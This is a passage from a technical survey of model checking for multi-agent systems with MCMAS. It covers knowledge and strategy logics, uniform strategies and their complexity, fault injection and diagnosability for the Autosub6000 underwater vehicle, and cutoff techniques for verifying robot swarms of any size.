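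If Ann remembers the first evening, she can work out who paid. She learned from the even count that evening that nobody at the table had paid, so Ben's "different" was honest and the hidden coin must show tails. His "same" on the second evening must then be a reversed answer. With perfect recall, K_Ann paid_Ben is true and the anonymity formula is false.

MCMAS would not warn the modeller of this. The modeller can add the first evening's announcements to Ann's local state, a technique that Lomuscio and colleagues describe as encoding a bounded form of perfect recall. But the modeller must then decide in advance what is worth remembering, and each added variable can double the number of states. Published models sometimes leave out even what the diners have just heard. In Lomuscio and Penczek's description, a diner's local state records whether the two coins match, whether the diner paid, and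 whether the count was odd or even, but not who announced what. The protocol does preserve anonymity when diners remember individual announcements, as the worked round illustrates, but checking a model with the smaller local state does not prove this.

Observational semantics can err only by underestimating what an agent knows, because an agent that remembers its history can tell apart every pair of situations that a forgetful agent can, and perhaps more. Any fact the forgetful agent knows, the other knows too. A positive result about the Sender's knowledge in the bit transmission protocol therefore still holds if the Sender remembers its history. Anonymity requires that observers not know something, so a positive result for it holds only against observers who remember no more than the model allows.

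### The cost of checking knowledge

If the states are listed individually, the time needed to check a formula about time and observational knowledge grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. But engineers write programs, and state explosion can make the model exponentially larger than the program. Lomuscio and Raimondi proved in 2006 that checking CTL formulas with knowledge operators on such programs is PSPACE-complete. The memory required therefore grows only polynomially with the length of the program and the formula, but the problem is as hard as any that can be solved in polynomial memory. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PSPACE-complete problem. Checking CTL without knowledge operators is already PSPACE-complete on concurrent programs, so adding observational knowledge does not put the problem in a harder class. Binary decision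 diagrams often avoid the worst case, although they do not improve it.

Perfect recall requires more computation because the checker has to track the set of states an agent still considers possible after everything it has seen. A model with N states can have up to 2^N such sets, and knowledge about other agents' knowledge requires sets of sets. Van der Meyden and Shilov showed in 1999 that model checking LTL formulas with knowledge remains decidable under perfect recall, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the computation their method needs. Adding either common knowledge or ATL's strategy operators makes the problem undecidable.

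In 2015 MCK supported perfect recall only for a single agent, and *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking Using Conditional Independence (Extended Abstract)* (2017) still describes it as the only symbolic checker for knowledge that supported perfect recall at all. The longer version, *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (2016), reports that MCK took 2,775 seconds to check the dining cryptographers protocol with perfect recall for 12 diners. Using conditional independence to simplify the problem before the main computation cut this to 0.05 seconds, and 100 diners took 9.69 seconds. The formula concerns what one diner knows at the end of a three-step protocol, so there is very little history to remember.

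## Tian Ji's horse race: verifying and finding strategies

In a Chinese story, the general Tian Ji races his horses against the king's over three rounds. Each side has a fast, a medium and a slow horse, and runs each horse once. The king has the faster horse in every class, but any horse beats an opponent from a lower class. The rules require horses of the same class to race each other, so Tian Ji should lose every round. But he knows that the king will run his horses from fastest to slowest, and he is willing to cheat. He runs his slow horse against the king's fast one, his fast horse against the medium one and his medium horse against the slow one, and wins two rounds to one.

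Lomuscio and colleagues use the story to show that MCMAS can find a strategy as well as check one. In their model the king's protocol allows only the known order, while Tian Ji's allows any horse he has left. The formula is

⟨⟨TianJi⟩⟩ F win,

and MCMAS reports that it is true. It also returns a witness, a part of the model that makes the formula true. The witness contains Tian Ji's action in each state along the way, which is the strategy itself. The tool's support for this kind of strategy synthesis is limited (it "can often" return a witness), but any strategy it does return obeys the protocols.

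In another example, MCMAS checks a strategy that a person supplied. A warden questions a group of prisoners one at a time, in a random order, in a room with a light that each may switch on or off. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has been in the room. The prisoners' protocols in the model already contain a known solution, so when MCMAS finds ⟨⟨Prisoners⟩⟩ F release true, it confirms that this solution works. The puzzle has 100 prisoners, but the largest model tested had 25 and took between 6,083 and 8,682 seconds, depending on the variable order.

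### Computing what a group can force

The algorithm for ATL depends on an operation that takes a group of agents and a set X of target states, and finds the states from which the group can force the system into X in a single step. MCMAS first collects every pair of a state and a joint action of the group that leads into X for some choice of actions by the other agents. It then removes every pair that can also lead outside X. If a state still has a pair left, the group has a joint action in that state that leads into X whatever the others do.

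To evaluate ⟨⟨TianJi⟩⟩ F win, the checker starts from the winning states and applies this operation until the set stops growing. The race has 12 states if one records the horses left and the score:

- Start: the final state in which Tian Ji has won 2–1.
- Round 1 adds the state where the score is 1–1, Tian Ji has his medium horse left and the king has his slow one.
- Round 2 adds the state where Tian Ji is 0–1 down, with his fast and medium horses left against the king's medium and slow ones.
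- Round 3 adds the initial state.
- Round 4 adds nothing, and the loop ends.

The initial state is in the set, so the formula is true. Each state entered the set because of a particular action, and following these actions forward from the initial state gives the order slow, fast, medium, which is the only one of the six possible orders that wins.

For a formula of the form ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ G φ, the set shrinks instead. The checker starts with all states where φ is true and removes those from which the group cannot force the system to stay in the set.

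The words "whatever the others do" make no difference in this race because the king never has a choice. The formula is true exactly when some path leads to a win, so here it is equivalent to the CTL formula EF win. If the king could also run his horses in any order, and both sides chose at the same moment, neither could force a win. Against any strategy of Tian Ji's, the king wins 3–0 if he happens to pick the same class each time, and Tian Ji wins 2–1 against any strategy of the king's if he happens to pick the right replies. In ATL, then, one side can lack a winning strategy without the other side having one.

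Lomuscio and colleagues timed the original race with up to 40 horses and with each of MCMAS's four initial variable orders. The times are in seconds, and a timeout means more than 24 hours:

| Horses | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 50 | 260 | 38 | 38 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1,613 | 1,011 | 1,002 |
| 35 | 2,450 | 2,307 | 525 | 2,078 |
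| 40 | 224 | 329 | timeout | 3,279 |

With the first order, the time grew about a hundredfold from 10 to 20 horses and twentyfold from 20 to 30. It fell between 35 and 40, which Lomuscio and colleagues attribute to the more regular structure of the larger model. They recommend the first order for large models, but it was the slowest of the four at 35 horses, so the recommendation rests on a single row. Even so, one side can run 20 horses in about 2.4 × 10^18 different sequences, too many for a program to try individually.

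### The hidden coin

Suppose a coin lies under a cup and an agent must say which side is up. The model has two initial states, heads and tails, and the agent's local state is the same in both. In the heads state, the action "say heads" leads to a win whatever anyone else does, and in the tails state "say tails" does. The operation described above therefore returns both states, and MCMAS in its default mode reports that ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ X win is true (X means "at the next step").

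This happens because the algorithm picks an action for each global state separately, as if the agent could see the coin. A uniform strategy has to pick the same action in both states. There are only two such strategies, always saying heads and always saying tails, and each loses in one of the initial states.

MCMAS checks uniform strategies when run with the option `-uniform`. It generates models in which the agents act uniformly and accepts the formula if at least one of them satisfies it in every initial state. No such model exists for the coin, so the formula is false.

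Tian Ji's strategy passes this stricter test because he never has to act differently in two situations that look the same to him. His protocol depends on which horses he has left, so his local state must record them, and that state differs from round to round.

A true result in the default mode means only that the other agents cannot stop the group from succeeding if the group guesses correctly. Lomuscio and colleagues say that such guessing "is not considered useful when reasoning in terms of strategic abilities". A false result is more informative, because a group that cannot force an outcome even when it may choose a different action in every global state has no uniform strategy for that outcome either. The default mode, which also takes much less computation, is therefore enough to show that an intruder cannot force a breach, but showing that a team of robots can complete its task requires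 the uniform option.

The printed definition of the uniform option requires uniform choices from "the agents", apparently including those outside the group. If a single model also fixes the opponents' actions, a formula could be true because those actions happen to suit the group. This cannot affect the coin example, where nobody else has a choice, but when opponents do have choices, it is safer to test the option first on a small case with a known answer.

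### Knowing that a winning action exists

In the default mode, K_agent ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ X win is also true. A winning action exists in both states the agent considers possible, so the agent knows that there is one, but there is no action that it knows will win. Philosophers call knowing that a winning action exists *de dicto* knowledge and knowing which action wins *de re* knowledge, and an agent that has to act needs the *de re* kind.

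A uniform strategy can win without the agent knowing that it will. If the coin shows heads, "always say heads" is a uniform strategy that wins from the actual state, but the agent can't see the coin. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of ability. A group has *objective* ability if some uniform strategy succeeds from the current state. It has *subjective* ability if one uniform strategy succeeds from every state that any member of the group considers possible. With the coin under the cup, the agent has objective ability in both states and subjective ability in neither.

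MCMAS gives the sensible answer for the coin because both states are initial, so the same strategy must work in both. If only heads were initial and tails could arise later, MCMAS with the uniform option would accept "always say heads" at the start, although the agent could not know that this was right. Checking subjective ability therefore requires the initial states to include every state the group might confuse with them.

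### The cost of uniform strategies

The fixed-point algorithm cannot find uniform strategies, because a choice in one state restricts the choices in other states that look the same to the agent. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard alternative, which is to guess a uniform strategy, delete every transition that the strategy never uses, and then use the ordinary CTL procedure to check that all remaining paths meet the goal. A real program has to search for the strategy instead of guessing it, and an agent with 20 local states and two actions in each has more than a million strategies.

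If the input lists every state individually, model checking ATL with complete information takes polynomial time. With uniform strategies, the problem becomes Δ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a polynomial-time program could solve given instant answers to NP questions.

He and colleagues prove that checking ATL with uniform strategies is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete when the input is a compact description, as it is in MCMAS. Pᴺᴱˣᴾ contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with instant answers to problems in NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time. Huang, Chen and Su had earlier placed the problem in NEXP, and the 2026 paper corrects this. With complete information, checking ATL on such descriptions is EXP-complete.

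The computational complexity also depends on whether ability is objective or subjective. Deciding whether a group has the objective ability to reach a goal in one step is PSPACE-complete on compact descriptions, since the group only needs one good joint action for the current state. For subjective ability, the same one-step problem is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete. Ann may consider many states possible in which Ben's local state differs, so the two have to fix an action for each of Ben's local states, not only the actual one.

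### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

All these strategies are memoryless, since they depend only on the current local state. An agent with perfect recall could base its action on everything it has seen. It could still use any memoryless strategy that works, and it may succeed where every memoryless strategy fails.

No algorithm can check ATL in general when agents have both perfect recall and incomplete information. Other researchers had announced this result, citing unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a finite game with three agents. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok, which means that agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever, is true in this game if and only if the machine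 never halts. An algorithm that could check the formula for every such game could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The game has finitely many states, but the machine's tape can grow without limit, so in their proof Dima and Ţiplea store the tape in the game's possible histories. Agent 3 decides at certain points which way the game branches, and each branch represents either one cell of the tape or the border between two cells. All histories of a given length together represent the whole tape at one moment.

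Agent 1 cannot tell the history for a cell from the history for the border on its right, and agent 2 cannot tell the history for that border from the one for the next cell. When the machine moves right, agent 1 can avoid the error state at the old cell only by taking the action that names the move. It must then take the same action at the border. Agent 2 has to respond there with a matching action, which it must also take at the next cell, so that cell receives the machine's new state. This chain has the same structure as the one that prevented common knowledge in the bit transmission protocol, where the Sender's and the Receiver's uncertainty alternated.

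The construction needs two cooperating agents who each see something that the other does not. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable for some restricted classes of games, including those with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. MCMAS avoids the undecidability by using memoryless strategies.

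### Strategies as named objects

An ATL formula says that a strategy exists but cannot refer to it again. This rules out statements such as "neither player can do better against the other's present strategy", which defines a Nash equilibrium. Strategy logic gives strategies names. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced a first version, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, developed the more general one that the Imperial group adopted. In this logic ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ φ means "there is a strategy x such that φ", and (a, x) φ means "φ holds when agent a follows x". An equilibrium in the horse race is then a pair of strategies x and y that satisfies two conditions:

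⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (TianJi, z)(King, y) F win → (TianJi, x)(King, y) F win

⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (TianJi, x)(King, z) F kingwins → (TianJi, x)(King, y) F kingwins.

The first condition is that if some strategy of Tian Ji's beats y, then x does. The second is the same condition for the king, with x and y swapped. Putting ⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩ in front of their conjunction gives a formula that is true exactly when an equilibrium exists. If the king is free to choose his order, the formula is false, because under every pair of strategies the loser could have won by changing only his own.

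*MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) presents a version of MCMAS for strategy logic with knowledge operators. It uses memoryless strategies because of the undecidability result. MCMAS computes a set of states, but MCMAS-SLK computes a set of pairs, each containing a state and an assignment of strategies to names. Its decision diagrams therefore need extra Boolean variables to record what each strategy does in each local state.

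These variables can greatly increase the time and memory a check needs. For 17 dining cryptographers, MCMAS-SLK checked the usual anonymity formula in 0.13 seconds once it had computed the reachable states. A version that quantified over everyone's strategies took 768 seconds. The developers also tried a cake-cutting problem, in which the tool had to find a rule for dividing a cake such that the players have at least one Nash equilibrium and every equilibrium gives each player a fair share. It found a rule for two players and a cake of size 2. With a cake of size 3, the check failed because the encoding needed 105 Boolean variables and the diagrams grew to around a billion nodes, even though the model has only 29 reachable states. The size of the state space, the usual measure of difficulty in model checking, is a poor predictor of the time and memory needed to check formulas like these.

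A year later, *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications* (Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano, 2015) made a different compromise. It allows perfect recall but assumes that every agent sees the whole global state. Even then, checking full strategy logic is impractical, because no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the memory required. The paper therefore restricts formulas to one goal at a time. A formula first quantifies over all its strategies, then binds each agent to a strategy once, and then states a temporal goal. All of ATL fits this pattern, but the equilibrium formula does not, because it binds the agents in several different ways. Model checking the restricted logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, which is no worse than for ATL*, the extension of ATL that allows any LTL formula as a group's goal.

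Their example is a game of rock-paper-scissors that continues until somebody wins. The formula

x ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ (1, x)(2, y) G ¬(won1 ∨ won2)

says that for every strategy x of player 1 there is a strategy y of player 2 such that nobody ever wins. It is true, because player 2 can copy every move. The ATL formula ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ G ¬(won1 ∨ won2) is false, because there player 2 must choose without knowing player 1's move.

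The checker turns the one-goal formula into a game between two imaginary players, one for the "for every" quantifiers and one for the "there is" quantifiers. In each round they choose actions in the order the quantifiers appear. An automaton built from the temporal goal tracks whether the play so far is consistent with that goal. Solving the game answers the model checking question and produces the strategies. Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano tested the checker by having it synthesise a fair scheduler for processes.

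### Recent work on strategic ability

Neither compromise has removed the basic difficulty, and work from 2025 and 2026 is still divided between them. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents an automata-based tool for ATL* in which strategies depend on the entire history of states, with versions for infinite and finite runs. A paper by He and colleagues keeps to memoryless strategies and incomplete information, and also settles the complexity of model checking the logic behind MCMAS-SLK. On compact descriptions, the problem is complete for AEXP(poly), a class that contains Pᴺᴱˣᴾ. This fits the cake-cutting result, where even a tiny model was too hard to check.

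Other tools are designed to avoid the full search. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) lists several newer checkers alongside MCMAS and MCMAS-SLK, including VITAMIN, by Ferrando and Malvone, and a version of STV that simplifies the model before searching for a strategy. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) merges states into a smaller model, for which the answer may be true, false or "unknown". If it is unknown, the user has to refine the model and try again.

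*I Would If I Could* extends ATL with knowledge to systems where the actions available to agents can change. A formula can then express what a group could do after such a change. The checker must compute the effect of each change before it evaluates the strategy operators in its scope, because a strategy that existed before may no longer be available.

*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) formally connects incomplete information with hyperproperties, which are requirements that compare several runs of a system. Uniformity can be read as a hyperproperty because an agent that has the same local state at some point in two runs must then take the same action in both. The anonymity of the dining cryptographers is another hyperproperty.

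## An autonomous underwater vehicle: knowing that a fault has occurred

Autosub6000 is an uncrewed submarine that surveys the ocean floor at depths of several thousand metres. It can travel 1,000 km and stay at sea for 8.6 days, and on missions under ice it has no contact with its ship and cannot be rescued. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues used MCMAS to check how the control system copes with faults and whether it can tell that one has occurred. The team came from Imperial College London, the University of Southampton and the National Oceanography Centre. Sandor Veres of Southampton said in The Engineer's *All systems go* that each such vehicle represents an investment of several million pounds, and that the method would be worth it if it saved just one.

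### From a control system to 27 agents

The vehicle's control system is a network of nodes, each with its own job. The model has 27 agents, which include these:

| Agent | What it models |
|---|---|
| Mission control | Runs the mission and ends it early if something goes wrong |
| Power node | Monitors the battery and notifies mission control when the voltage is too low |
| Echosounder | Detects objects ahead |
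| Horizontal avoidance | Turns the vehicle round, retreats to a safe distance and tries a parallel track |
| Avoidance timer, retreat counter | Track how long avoidance has lasted and how often the vehicle has retreated |
| Emergency abort | Reacts if the mission runs too long or the vehicle is too deep |
| Homing system | Steers towards the ship when it receives a homing signal |
| Human | The operator on the ship, who can have an acoustic beacon lowered to trigger homing |

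The team built the model of these agents in Simulink and Stateflow, which engineers already use for embedded systems, instead of writing it directly in ISPL. Simulink describes continuous behaviour and Stateflow describes state machines. The model file had 15,000 lines, and a compiler translated its state machines into ISPL.

MCMAS needs a finite number of states, but depth and voltage vary continuously. *Hybrid Automata Dicretising Agents for Formal Modelling of Robots* (Molnar and Veres, 2011) sets out a general theory for turning continuous models into discrete ones. It starts from hybrid automata, which are state machines whose real-valued variables change continuously within each state, and abstracts each one into a discrete agent. The agent works with sentences that a subroutine evaluates as true or false. Such a model records whether the vehicle is too deep, but not its exact depth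 or rate of descent.

### Injecting faults automatically

A model built from a design describes a vehicle without faults. *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance* (Ezekiel and Lomuscio, 2009) presents a compiler that adds faults to any ISPL program. For each fault, the compiler creates an extra agent called the fault injector. One initial state allows the injector to act and another does not, so the new model contains both correct and faulty runs. When the injector is allowed to act, it chooses at each step whether to inject the fault.

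The compiler also rewrites the agent that suffers the fault. It restricts the original lines of the evolution function to steps without an injection, and adds new lines for the others. In their example, the fault inverts the variable `rec` of the Receiver in the bit transmission protocol, which records whether the bit has arrived. The new lines are, slightly condensed:

```
rec=true if rec=false and Receiver_FI_rec.Action=inject_fault;
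rec=false if rec=true and Receiver_FI_rec.Action=inject_fault;
```

Other faults freeze a variable at its current value or set it to a random value. Later versions of the compiler also let the user choose when a fault starts or ends. For example, it can start at a random moment or end after a particular action.

With the inversion fault, the Receiver can acknowledge a bit that never arrived. The formula AG(recack → K_S(K_R bit0 ∨ K_R bit1)), which says that a Sender with an acknowledgement knows that the Receiver knows the bit, was true of the original protocol and is now false. Ezekiel and Lomuscio then restrict it to runs in which the injector may not act:

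AG(¬fault → (recack → K_S(K_R bit0 ∨ K_R bit1))).

They report that MCMAS finds this true, but by the definition of K it should be false for the model they print. The condition ¬fault limits the states in which the checker evaluates the formula, but K still ranges over every reachable state, including those in faulty runs. A Sender with a genuine acknowledgement has the same local state as one with a spurious acknowledgement, so it cannot know that the Receiver has the bit. The possibility of a fault can therefore prevent an agent from knowing something even in runs without faults.

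A formula for what an agent knows if everything works must put that assumption inside the knowledge operator, as in K_i(¬fault → φ), and inside any nested K. *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio, 2005) had already used an operator of this kind, for what one agent knows on the assumption that another is working correctly.

### Tolerating a fault and knowing about it

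A system tolerates a fault if a required property φ still holds when the fault can occur. For a fault k, with another fault j excluded, the formula is

AG((¬faulty_j ∧ faulty_k) → φ),

where "faulty" means that the fault may occur at some point in the run. Weaker formulas cover recovery. AG(injected → AF φ) requires that φ becomes true at some point after every injection, and AG(injected → EF φ) requires only that it can.

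Diagnosability concerns information. Rintanen and Grastien, in *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, define it as the question whether it is always possible to know whether a system has exhibited a failure. The formula for MCMAS goes back to Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009), in *An Automated Approach to Verifying Diagnosability in Multi-agent Systems*. Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2010), in *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, give it as

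¬E(¬injected U (injected ∧ ¬AF K_i(injecting ∨ stopped))).

E(p U q) means that on some path q eventually becomes true and p holds until then. "Injecting" means that the fault can occur at the present step, and "stopped" means that it has occurred and can no longer occur. The whole formula means that in every run, after the fault first occurs, agent i eventually learns of it. The formula sets no deadline, so a vehicle that learned of a leak only on the last day of its mission would still satisfy it.

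In a small invented example, a vehicle can tolerate a fault but cannot diagnose it. To surface, the controller orders two latches to drop one weight each, and losing either weight is enough to bring the vehicle up. Latch A may be jammed from the start, while latch B always works. The controller's local state records only whether the vehicle is deep or at the surface. The system has four reachable states because the vehicle can be in either place with latch A jammed or working.

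The formula AG(jammed → AF surface) is true, because latch B drops its weight. AG(jammed → AF K_controller jammed) is false. The controller cannot distinguish a state with a jammed latch from the corresponding state with a working one, so it never knows about the fault. If the crew then fits new weights and sends the vehicle down again, it dives with only one working latch, and a fault in latch B would leave it on the seabed.

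A sensor on latch A would fix this. Both latches are closed while the vehicle is deep, but at the surface the sensor shows latch A open if it worked and closed if it jammed, so the controller learns of the fault by the end of the dive. A vehicle with a single latch and a sensor would have the opposite problem, because it would know that the latch had jammed but could not surface.

Engineers can check diagnosability without a knowledge operator by building two copies of the system and forcing their observable variables to agree. If one copy can be faulty while the other is not, the fault is not diagnosable. Raimondi and colleagues compared this method with checking the formula AG(K_D fault ∨ K_D ¬fault), which means that the diagnoser D always knows whether there is a fault. Their test case was a circuit of seven breakers and four LEDs from Livingstone, a diagnosis system developed at NASA.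 Even when D was a pair of diagnosers that pooled their observations, the fault was not diagnosable, because they could not tell a breaker that was correctly off from a faulty one.

MCMAS took 2.4 seconds and used 90 Boolean variables, while the temporal checker NuSMV took 10.5 seconds and used 235 variables for the two copies. The comparison is not quite fair because the two-copy method gives the diagnosers perfect recall, whereas those in MCMAS remember only what their local states contain.

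### What MCMAS found about the vehicle

Ezekiel and colleagues chose thirteen faults in consultation with Autosub6000's engineers. Some are events that a healthy vehicle has to handle, such as an object ahead. The model had about 4.7 × 10^10 reachable states out of 6.2 × 10^27 possible states. MCMAS checked 85 formulas in just under two hours, using about 203 MB of memory.

The paper prints five of these formulas, all of them true, and does not give individual results for the other 80. One of the five concerns tolerance:

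AG((¬looksfaulty ∧ powerlow) → AF mte1).

Here mte1 is a state in which mission control ends the mission early. The formula means that if the battery has run low, the vehicle always reaches this state, provided that the operator never sees it behaving as if it were faulty. This condition presumably excludes runs in which the operator intervenes.

The formula about diagnosis describes what mission control (M) knows when it ends the mission:

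AG(mte1 → (K_M(power ∨ timer ∨ retries ∨ demands ∨ obstacle) ∧ ¬K_M power ∧ ¬K_M timer ∧ ¬K_M retries ∧ ¬K_M demands ∧ ¬K_M obstacle)).

The five names stand for a low battery and four failures of obstacle avoidance: the manoeuvre has lasted too long, the vehicle has retreated too often, the position control has no demands to follow, or the manoeuvre has failed to avoid the obstacle. Mission control therefore knows that one of the five faults has occurred, but not which one.

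Ezekiel and colleagues take this as evidence that mission control can diagnose these faults. That reading is generous, since most of the formula is about what mission control does not know. The positive part doesn't need a knowledge operator. Since mte1 is one of mission control's own states, mission control always knows when it is in that state, and K_M(power ∨ …) holds there exactly when the plain formula AG(mte1 → (power ∨ …)) is true. The negative part does need K, for the same reason that anonymity did. It means that for every state where the mission has ended because of a low battery, there is another state without a low battery that looks the same to mission control.

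A diagnosis this vague may be enough if the vehicle responds to all five faults by ending the mission. It would not be enough to choose between responses, such as saving power for one fault and leaving the area for another. The vehicle as a whole may well know more, because the power node monitors the battery. A formula about the distributed knowledge of mission control and the power node would test this, but the paper does not include one.

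The other three formulas follow knowledge from one agent to the next. The first is

¬E(¬K_sonar object U (K_sonar object ∧ ¬AF K_avoid(object ∨ (ice ∧ seabed)))).

This formula has the same form as the diagnosability formula, but starts when the echosounder knows of an object ahead rather than when a fault occurs. The avoidance agent must then eventually know that there is an object, or that the vehicle has reached its minimum distances from both the ice and the seabed. In one of the remaining two formulas, this knowledge passes from the avoidance agent to the avoidance timer. In the other, it passes to everybody in a group of four agents. The timer belongs to this group, so the group formula implies the timer formula.

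Engineers could also automate the search for the most precise diagnosis available to each agent. Ezekiel and Lomuscio describe an algorithm that takes an agent and a fault and checks whether the agent can identify the fault exactly. If not, it tries pairs of faults that include this one, then groups of three, and so on, skipping any group that contains a smaller one already found.

Ezekiel and colleagues tested the search on the token ring protocol for local networks, with six nodes and four faults, and the analysis took about 22 minutes. Only the node in charge of minor faults could diagnose the one minor fault in the test, and it could not distinguish that fault from a serious one. They had not yet tried the search on the submarine, where thirteen faults and 27 agents could require about 1.4 million formulas in the worst case.

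### From the model to the machine

The compilers automatically translated the model into ISPL and injected faults, but people wrote the original model. The team studied the existing design, consulted the engineers who had built the vehicle, and ran extensive simulations to check the model. MCMAS then exposed some bugs, which Ezekiel and colleagues attribute to minor oversights in their analysis. They corrected the model and checked the formulas again. The paper reports no error in the vehicle's design.

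They argue that the corrections increased confidence in the model, and that the results are therefore a "genuine assessment" of the vehicle's reliability. The corrections probably improved the model. But a formula can fail because the model is wrong or because the vehicle itself is flawed, and only evidence from the vehicle can show which. Simulating the model cannot provide that evidence, because any misunderstanding of the design would appear in the simulation too. The paper reports no comparison with data from the sea.

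Formulas about knowledge are sensitive to such errors. If the model leaves out something that can happen, agents may seem to know too much. For example, if a fault outside the thirteen, such as a software error in mission control, could also lead to mte1, mission control would no longer know that one of the five listed faults had occurred. Agents may also seem to know too little if the model allows something that cannot happen. A physically impossible combination of events could be the only reason mission control cannot tell a low battery from a failed manoeuvre.

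The contents of the local states matter just as much. The power node notifies mission control when the voltage falls, so the real software may well record that message. If it does, mission control has the information that it lacks according to the formula, and the model's local states omit it.

*Diagnosis of Autosub 6000 using Automatically Generated Software Models* replaces the hand-made model of the same vehicle with automatically generated ones. Dearden and Ernits (2013), in *Automated Fault Diagnosis for an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, used Livingstone 2 on board Autosub6000. Livingstone works from the commands a system receives and the outputs it produces, so a mistake in its model can show up as a diagnosis that does not fit what the vehicle is doing. However, it can diagnose only the current run, while MCMAS covers every run of its model before the vehicle is launched. The MCMAS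 model could have been tested against the real vehicle by replaying logs from earlier missions and checking that the model allowed every recorded sequence of events.

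## Robot swarms: verifying any number of agents

Every model so far has had a fixed number of agents, such as two trains, 60 diners or the 27 agents of a submarine's control system. A robot swarm is a group of identical, fairly simple robots that follow local rules. Its designer cannot fix the number of robots, because the swarm may set out with ten or a hundred and lose some on the way. A result for ten robots may not hold for eleven, and there are infinitely many sizes to check. Parameterised verification is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true for every number of agents. Panagiotis Kouvaros studied it in his Imperial College London thesis, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), and developed most of the methods below with Lomuscio.

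### One template, any number of copies

A parameterised interpreted system consists of a template agent and an environment. The template has the same four components as any agent in an interpreted system. For each number n, the concrete system S(n) contains n copies of the template and one environment.

In the asynchronous version, only one action happens at a time, and there are three kinds:

- an action that one agent (or the environment) performs alone;
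- an action that one agent and the environment perform together;
- an action that all the agents and the environment perform together.

A joint action can happen only when every participant's protocol allows it. An agent may stand still at any step, so the model covers robots that stop working.

Formulas use variables in place of agents' names. For any number of trains, the tunnel requirement is that AG(in_i → K_i ¬in_j) holds for every pair of different trains i and j. Since all trains are copies of one template, checking trains 1 and 2 is enough. The logic has no "next step" operator, because formulas could use it to count the agents.

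No algorithm can solve the problem in general. Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* cites Apt and Kozen's 1986 proof of this. They construct a family of finite systems in which the system of size n simulates the first n steps of a Turing machine. The formula "the machine has not halted" is then true for every n exactly when the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general. A practical method must therefore restrict the agents or the formulas, or it will sometimes give no answer.

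### Computing a cutoff

A cutoff is a number c such that a formula is true with c agents exactly when it is true with c agents and with every larger number. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, give a way to compute one if the system meets two conditions:

- The environment allows each shared action in only one of its local states.
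- In the system with a single agent, the environment never blocks that agent. Whenever the agent is ready for a shared action, so is the environment.

The cutoff is then max(2, m), where m is the number of agents that the formula mentions.

Their example is the earlier train model with any number of trains, all waiting at the start. The controller allows "enter" only when the signal is green and "exit" only when it is red, so the model meets the first condition. With one train there are three reachable states: waiting with a green signal, in the tunnel with a red one, and away with a green one. The train is ready to enter only in the first state and to exit only in the second, and the controller allows the action in both. The formula AG(in1 → K_1 ¬in2) mentions two trains, so the cutoff is 2. MCMAS finds the formula true on the two-train system, which has eight reachable states, so it is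 also true for any larger number of trains.

The proof compares runs of different lengths. If we delete every step by trains other than 1 and 2 from any run with a thousand trains, the remaining steps form a legal run of the two-train system, because the signal must return to green before a different train can enter. Trains 1 and 2 therefore cannot do anything in the larger system that they could not do by themselves. Conversely, the larger system can reproduce any run of the two-train system, because the extra agents can stand still. If an action requires every agent, each extra agent first follows agent 1's path to a state that allows the action.

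A controller that permanently closed the tunnel after the first train would fail the second condition, because that train would be blocked when it came back. The method would then give no answer, although the formula would still be true.

The whole procedure took less than 0.1 seconds. Checking 60 trains directly took 1,317 seconds, and 80 exceeded the one-hour limit. (The paper lists 1.15 × 10^27 states for 20 trains, but the model has 2^n + n·2^(n−1), which gives 1.15 × 10^7.)

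Some systems have no cutoff. In one example, an agent can complete a loop only after another agent has moved to a state from which it never returns. With c agents, one agent can complete at most c − 1 loops. A formula can count the loops, so for every c, some formula distinguishes a system of c agents from one of c + 1. Kouvaros considers such systems impractical and cites "strong empirical evidence" that real ones have cutoffs.

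### The alpha algorithm

The requirement that each shared action belong to one environment state is too strict for most swarms. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, remove it at the price of a much slower procedure. They test the result on the alpha algorithm, an existing method for keeping robots together. Each robot has a short-range wireless sensor and counts as connected if at least α other robots are in range. What it does next depends on its mode:

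| Mode | If connected | If not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | moves forward | turns round and switches to coherence mode |
| Coherence | turns 90° in a random direction and switches to forward mode | moves forward |

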